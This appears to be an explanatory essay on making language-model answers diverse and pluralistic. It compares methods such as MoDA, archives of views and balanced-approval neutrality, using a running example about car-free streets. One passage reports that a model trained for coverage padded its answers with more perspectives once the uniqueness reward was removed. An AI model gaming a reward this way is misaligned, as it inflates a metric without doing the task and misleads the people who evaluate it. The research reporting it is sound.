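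Friedman and Dieng point out that counting the filled cells of a quality-diversity grid requires choosing a cell size, while their Vendi score needs only a similarity function. That function determines what the score measures. If similarity is 1 for answers with the same position on car-free streets and 0 for all others, a 50/30/20 split among three positions scores 2.8, and a model that recommends exemptions 97% of the time scores about 1.2. The MoDA tests based similarity on text embeddings instead.

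The table shows results with Qwen3-8B's optional reasoning step ("thinking") turned off. In HypoBench, the model proposes hypotheses that could explain a dataset, and in PreScience, it writes the title and abstract of a plausible future paper.

| Test set | SBERT diversity: start | DivPO | MoDA | Vendi score: start | DivPO | MoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Chat, prompts not used in training | 0.132 | 0.274 | 0.482 | 1.83 | 2.86 | 4.40 |
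| NoveltyBench | 0.224 | 0.380 | 0.470 | 2.36 | 3.58 | 4.19 |
| HypoBench | 0.144 | 0.198 | 0.547 | 1.91 | 2.30 | 4.91 |
| PreScience | 0.155 | 0.233 | 0.176 | 1.94 | 2.41 | 2.10 |
| Average | 0.164 | 0.271 | 0.419 | 2.01 | 2.79 | 3.90 |

The paper's headline figures are a 265% gain in SBERT diversity over the starting model and a 76% lead over DivPO, both measured only on the Infinity-Chat prompts. Averaged over the four test sets, the gain is about 155% and the lead about 55%. The workshop version of *Forty Shades of Blue* reports a much smaller gain in SBERT diversity, 29.1%.

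General capability is the average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, with the roles left out. It was 62.9% for the starting model, 66.2% for DivPO and 73.2% for MoDA. MoDA's leads of 10.3 and 7.0 are therefore percentage points, although the abstract prints them as percentages. (The workshop version gives a gain of 22.4% on five benchmarks.)

More than four fifths of the gain over the starting model comes from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, the starting model scored 22.2% with thinking off and 64.9% with thinking on, so training probably brought out an ability the model already had. With thinking on, training raised average accuracy only from 75.8% to 76.8%.

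The quality of the varied answers is less certain. With thinking off, quality rose on NoveltyBench and fell slightly on HypoBench and PreScience. On the Infinity-Chat prompts, the researchers did not score the varied answers and used the benchmark accuracy as a substitute.

That gap matters most with thinking on, where SBERT diversity on those prompts reached 0.909. This means ten answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.09, about as low as Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers to different prompts. Similarity values can vary between embedding models, but answers this different may not all address the question. On NoveltyBench, quality with thinking on fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

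### One answer or six

The question of when Einstein's birthday is has one right answer, so at least five of six different replies would be wrong. For such questions, the developer leaves out the role line, and the model gives a single ordinary answer. DivPO and DARLING don't offer this option, because they change how the model answers every prompt.

The switch seems to work well, mostly limiting the effects of training to answers given under the roles. One variant trained on the diversity reward, with no reward for quality, had an accuracy of 10.7% under the roles but 61.1% without them, close to the starting model's 62.9%.

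The roles contributed much less to the variety. In a comparison that used shorter training, SBERT diversity rose from 0.132 to 0.257 with six roles, and to 0.239 when every answer used role 1. Assigning the roles to the untrained model raised diversity only to 0.145. So most of the gain came from rewarding differences between samples, which doesn't require several roles.

The software still needs a rule for when to use the roles. A person who asks about car-free streets once, in the ordinary mode, gets one answer, and *Forty Shades of Blue* does not report how much these answers vary between users. The developer could show all six answers, or give each user a random role so that different people see different answers.

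### Distance instead of cells

MoDA is simpler to set up than quality-diversity search and takes less compute to use. Nobody has to define descriptors or a grid, and the trained model can respond to a new question with six calls, while QDAIF needed about 6,000 to fill a small archive. Training took about 24 hours on four high-end graphics cards for two passes through the 10,000 prompts.

In exchange, the developer gives up control over what varies. In one of the paper's examples, a request for a well-received book, the starting model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MoDA gave six different books, but four of the titles contained "Night" or "Midnight". For a rum cocktail, the starting model gave three piña coladas and three margaritas, which normally contain tequila. MoDA gave a mojito and five other drinks, one presented in the voice of an archivist from an invented world. The drinks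 differ, but so do the voices, and an embedding may reflect both. For a chess move, roles 3 and 6 gave almost identical replies, so the roles were not fully distinct.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes embeddings as capturing a combination of meaning and style. This could make MoDA reward the wrong differences in texts about car-free streets. Two arguments for exemptions, one written as a memo and one as a bedtime story, might have embeddings that are further apart than those of two similarly worded texts on opposite sides.

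Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, increasing the number of topics, the evenness of their shares or the distance between them in five steps, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. They advise against using average pairwise distance, the basis of SBERT diversity, because it did poorly. The Vendi score did better, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. An embedding model built to capture style could not detect the differences in topic. Sets of ten answers may behave differently, but the Vendi scores in the MoDA tests deserve more weight than the SBERT figures.

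The quality threshold can also exclude views, because it is the same for all of them. Suppose the starting model has already collapsed onto exemptions, and its five answers score between 0.85 and 0.95 with an average of 0.9. With α at 0.5, the threshold is 0.875. A case for broad expansion that scores 0.8 and a defence of current access that scores 0.7 both fail, so neither is rewarded for being different, whereas MAP-Elites would keep both.

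*Forty Shades of Blue* notes that other measures of difference could replace embedding distance. A developer could set the distance between two answers to 1 if they take different positions and 0 if they take the same one. But if six roles split evenly across three positions, they would earn no diversity reward, because every answer would have a neighbour at distance 0. Using three roles would fix that, as would DARLING's rule of counting the share of answers that differ. Either way, someone would first have to list the positions, as they would for an archive.

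## From varied outputs to plural views: what an archive would have to do

To preserve views, an archive needs cells that stand for views, so someone has to list the positions and decide which reasons count as different. With good texts in those cells, a chatbot could present several views in one reply or argue for the one a user requests. The archive would not show how many people hold each view, so matching public opinion would also take a survey.

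No published study seems to have built such an archive for a policy question. The closest example is the opinion task in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, which sorted texts about vegetables by sentiment alone. The design below, for the question about car-free streets, is an untested illustration.

### Cells for positions, reasons and values

*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) draws on 227 papers to order 15 concepts that researchers use to describe a text's perspective, from general ones such as values to specific ones such as claims. It also cites an earlier three-level hierarchy of stances, arguments and values. The illustration turns these levels into three descriptors of a text: its position, its main reason, and the value its writer puts first.

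| Position | Main reason | Value put first | What the text might argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep current access | Deliveries | Livelihood | Small shops can't survive if vans can't stop outside |
| Keep current access | Limited mobility | Equality | Permit schemes always leave out some people who need a car |
| Expand with exemptions | Limited mobility | Equality | Permits protect disabled residents, and fewer cars make crossing easier |
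| Expand broadly | Road safety | Security | Children should be able to walk to school without an adult |

Concern for people with limited mobility can lead to two positions, depending on whether the writer trusts exemptions to work. An archive sorted only by position would keep just one of the two arguments for current access. Sorting by sentiment would be worse, because "Cars are ruining this street" is negative in tone but supports broad expansion. Daffara and colleagues discuss a similar example, an attack on a gun ban that is negative throughout but supports access to guns.

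With three positions, five reasons and four values, the grid has 60 cells. Some combinations may have no supporters, and a language model told to fill every cell would invent views that nobody holds. Residents should therefore supply the reasons and values through interviews or open survey questions, and the designer should remove any cell that no resident recognises. Values are hard to identify in a short text, as Daffara and colleagues note, so a cautious designer might start with position and reason (15 cells) and add values only if people can label them consistently.

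As with QDAIF's poems, prompts that name each cell could probably fill the grid, so evolution would only be needed to improve the drafts.

### Judging texts without favouring a side

MAP-Elites compares texts only within a cell, so each cell can have its own raters, even if some are stricter than others. A fact-checker can first reject texts with false claims, and then people who hold the view a cell represents can rate how well each remaining text states it.

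Opponents of a view should not also rate the texts that defend it, because they would reward concessions, as a judge that prefers conciliatory writing would. Suppose one defence of current access gets an approval of 0.9 from its supporters and 0.4 from everyone else, while a milder version gets 0.6 from both. A rule that favoured equal approval would keep the milder text.

Equal approval makes more sense as a test of the final reply, which has to serve everybody. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral response as one with "maximum equal approval". The definition first rules out any response if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. It then selects the remaining response with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

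Suppose three replies about car-free streets get these scores from supporters of broad expansion and of current access:

| Reply | Supporters of expansion | Supporters of current access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Both sides prefer B to C, so C drops out even though its gap is zero. B then wins because its gap is smaller than A's. This rules out a bland refusal that everyone dislikes equally, as long as a better reply exists.

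To test the definition, Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 people in the US. They chose 20 divisive policy issues and wrote ten prompts for each, based on real Reddit posts. Participants stated their positions and rated responses without knowing which model had produced them. The most successful kind of response had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. On average, approval of these balanced responses differed by less than 5% between the two sides and was less than 10% lower than approval of responses that took the rater's own side. The default responses of four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives, but Grok's did not.

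These results are encouraging for an archive used to write balanced replies, but both sides can approve of a reply that isn't accurate, for example because it leaves out a fact that neither likes. The study also divided people into two sides, while the streets question has three positions. The definition extends to more groups, but satisfying three groups equally is likely to be harder.

Human ratings are expensive. If the search tried 50 texts per cell in the 60-cell archive and ten people rated each text, it would need 30,000 judgments, about as many as the number of responses that participants assessed across all 20 issues in Stray and colleagues' study. A language model would probably have to do most of the rating during the search, with residents checking the finalists.

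### Several views in one reply

For Overton pluralism, the software could give the elites to a language model and ask for a single reply. Wu and Bodhwani recommend two measures. Coverage is the share of people's reasonable views that the reply includes, and validity is the share of the reply's views that people hold or find defensible. If residents recognise ten combinations of position and reason, and a reply presents six of them plus two that nobody holds, its coverage is 60% and its validity is 75%. Listing more views can raise coverage but lower validity.

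An earlier system, *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), used models where the archive would use texts. Its six "community models" were copies of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each commented on the user's question, and a larger model summarised the comments. This raised coverage of a list of relevant values by 68.5% on average, but from a low base. With ChatGPT as the larger model, the system covered only about 29% of the values, or about 38% with added models trained on cultural texts from different continents.

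The final summary also included only 51.2% of the community models' comments on average. An archive would have the same weakness, because even if every cell held a good text, readers would miss whatever the summarising model left out.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train one model to do the whole job. Their data pair each social situation with at least five reference perspectives. The model lists its own perspectives and then writes a summary for the reader. An embedding model matches the listed perspectives to the references, and GRPO rewards three things:

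- coverage, the share of references with a match, worth up to 1.5
- uniqueness, the share of listed perspectives that are distinct, worth up to 0.3
- correct formatting, worth up to 0.2

Each listed perspective can match only one reference. Without this rule, a single vague sentence could count as several views, and one version trained without it scored 39.4 instead of 54.6 on situations with five references. When the researchers removed the uniqueness reward, the model padded its answers to raise coverage, and they kept getting longer.

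The table compares the trained model with others. A language inference model estimates the probability that a response expresses a reference perspective, and the first score is the average of these estimates, as a percentage. OP-Bench is a separate benchmark whose questions were not in the training data.

| System | Reference perspectives | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no explicit request for several views | 21.0 | not given |
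| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly helped the small model, which beat Modular Pluralism without needing several models to answer each question. Its lead over GPT-5.4 disappeared on OP-Bench, so part of that lead probably came from learning the style and content of this set of references.

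Reward tilting does little harm here, because the highest-scoring reply contains many views. The greater risk is that the list of reference perspectives is incomplete, since a view missing from it earns no coverage reward. A language model generated these perspectives and people then reviewed them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the perspectives may lean towards the values of majority groups. An archive built from residents' own reasons could supply a better list for the same training method.

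### Serving a requested perspective

Labelled cells make some requests easy to answer. If a user wants the case for keeping current access based on deliveries, the software retrieves the elite from that cell. A request to put access for people with limited mobility first is harder, because that label matches texts for more than one position. The chatbot should then explain how the same priority can lead to each position, or ask whether the user trusts exemptions.

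Requests that name a group are harder to answer because the archive records views but not who holds them. If a user asks what older residents think, choosing one cell to represent them would be stereotyping. The designer would need survey data that link groups to cells, and an accurate answer would usually be a mixture of views from several cells.

Modular Pluralism handles such requests by having the larger model choose the community comment that best reflects the named group. With this method, ChatGPT picked the group's most common answer on 56.4% of a set of US survey questions, up from 53.1%. This test is generous because it ignores everyone in the group who gave other answers.

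Demographic groups may be the wrong unit. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, inferred short descriptions of people's values from their judgments and grouped people by those descriptions. These groups predicted new judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups. This supports using reasons and values as descriptors, and keeping age, sex and party to check whether the archive has left anyone out.

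### Matching the public's shares

Filling every cell does not produce distributional pluralism, because a random choice among cells gives each view a share set by the grid, not by how many residents hold it. Wu and Bodhwani point out that, with equal weights, splitting one view in two can increase its influence. If the designer splits "deliveries" into deliveries to shops and deliveries to homes, but only under current access, the grid gains four cells and current access's share of the answers rises from 33% to 37.5%, even though residents' views have not changed.

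The archive therefore needs separate weights:

probability of a cell = share of residents with that position × share of those residents who give that reason and value

The survey has to ask for these shares directly. Preference matching would not supply them, because pairwise comparisons don't reveal first choices.

Modular Pluralism uses weights in a similar way. The larger model produces a separate distribution over the possible answers after reading each community model's comment, and the software takes a weighted average of these distributions. The weights could be, for example, the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. With base models, this brought answers 14.9% closer to national survey results on average, but the gain was 25.8% for the US and 9.3% for Nigeria. The community models had learned mostly from US sources, and changing the weights cannot add an opinion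 that none of them expresses.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, does without communities and trains on survey shares directly. For each question, training minimises

−Σ P(v) log Q(v)

where P(v) is the share of people who chose answer v and Q(v) is the model's probability for it. The minimum is at Q = P. For the streets question, the ideal model would answer 50/30/20, and a majority would gain nothing beyond its actual share.

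Jo trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on part of a set of 1,506 US opinion questions. Jo measured Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move along the ordered answers to turn one distribution into the other. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced this distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Using the best single temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17, because temperature can't change which answers are more likely than others.

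Free-text answers were much harder. Jo also trained the model on *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people questions such as what people read besides books. None of the model's answers matched the survey on about 30% of questions before training and about 20% of the test questions after it. The trained model also lost some of its creative ability. Training on one political topic helped with another only to the extent that the topics were related. So a developer couldn't safely assume that a model trained on national opinion surveys can predict what a city's residents think about streets.

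A small average distance can hide a missing view. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people split 70/20/10 and a model answers 70/30/0. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, is only 0.1, but the view held by one person in ten is missing. A model that answered 60/20/20 would be at the same distance but include all three views. An archive can guarantee that each listed view keeps a text even when the weights are slightly wrong.

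### Whose ratings train the model

Any of these systems can take on the outlook of the people who rate its texts. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by having 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate a model's responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Raters of the same response disagreed in about 85% of cases.

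The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. A similar gap separated models trained on White participants' ratings from those trained on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings produced answers 3.4 points less toxic than training on men's.

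These differences are easy to misread. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had, so their models may have changed less because they saw less to correct. GPT-4o-mini scored the final outputs, so the results also depend on how that model scores emotional awareness. Agreement within each group was also low, so the conservative ratings, for example, don't represent a single conservative view.

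In another experiment, Ali and colleagues changed how they handled disagreement while keeping the same raters. A more negative number means a larger reduction in toxicity.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

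Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting, and the researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings (second row) worked almost as well, even though it erases disagreement by turning a 1 and a 5 into a 3. The benefit may come mainly from using everyone's ratings and how strongly they felt, both of which majority voting partly discards. Training only on unanimous cases also leaves far less data.

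The case against discarding minority ratings still holds, but the experiment measured the toxicity of answers generated with deterministic sampling, which gives the same answer every time. It did not test whether the trained models expressed more views. For an archive, the practical lesson is to store each rating with the rater's own position, so the designer can see whether the elite for current access satisfies the people who want current access.

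### Who chooses the axes

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that no universal measure of diversity is adequate, and that the people affected should say which differences matter. In one of the paper's experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse, who by default was a woman in a relationship with a man. Someone who measured only vocabulary or plot could have found plenty of variety and missed this. Similarly, a planner sorting reasons for and against car-free streets into traffic, trade and air quality might never think of a resident who fears being cut off from visitors.

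The best argument for leaving the choice to experts is that participants also have interests. An organised group could ask for ten versions of its own argument and get ten cells. Experts can merge duplicates, apply the same rules to every question and publish those rules for criticism. They can also work quickly, whereas holding a public consultation on every question a chatbot receives would be impossible.

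Learning the axes from judgments, as Sorensen does with values, might avoid both problems. But Wu and Bodhwani warn that a cluster can predict ratings well without corresponding to any real community or value. For a question this local, residents seem the better source of reasons. Experts could then merge the duplicates, and residents could check that the merging kept every distinction they care about.

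### Do fringe or false views deserve a cell?

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, which can be conclusively verified or which an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds accept. Presenting alternatives beside a correct answer creates false balance. The search also keeps improving the text in each cell, so every view in the archive gets a polished argument. *Modular Pluralism* warns that hateful fringe communities might seek representation in the same way as neglected ones.

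Whoever decides which views are reasonable can exclude an inconvenient minority by calling its view unreasonable. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark of perspectives drawn from arguments, lists the difficulty of selecting "valid" perspectives among the field's open problems. Popularity is a poor guide to validity, since a view can be rare because few people have the experience behind it. If 0.2% of residents depend on a particular kind of vehicle, a random survey of 500 has only a 63% chance of including any of them. A designer who relied on the survey alone could easily leave out the people a policy affects most.

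Separating factual claims from priorities settles many cases. Suppose a resident opposes car-free streets because they think ambulances couldn't enter, but the city's plan lets them through. The archive should leave out the false claim but can store the concern about emergency response, with an argument that parked bikes or café tables might delay an ambulance, if there is evidence for that. Priorities that demean other residents are harder to handle because fact-checking can't settle them, and the developer would have to exclude them under a published rule.

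### Every view, or the public's proportions?

People who ask for advice have a strong claim to see every serious view. If a chatbot sampled one view per answer, in proportion to how many residents hold it, one user in five would get only the case for current access and might take it for the chatbot's considered advice. A good argument is also just as useful when few people have heard it.

Giving each view equal space can also mislead, because three paragraphs of the same length could suggest that opinion is evenly divided when 90% of residents agree. Including more views also makes a reply longer, and one that covered all 60 cells would probably help nobody. Stray and colleagues point out that adding one group's perspective may lower another group's approval. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that coverage of views had a moderate negative correlation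 with political neutrality.

For someone who asks once, the better reply seems to be one short paragraph for each position, with the share of residents who hold it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing the support for each answer to counter false balance, though they note that language models had difficulty doing this. With an archive, the software could copy the figures from the survey, so the model would not have to estimate them. Sampling replies in proportion to the public's views is still better for piloting a survey.
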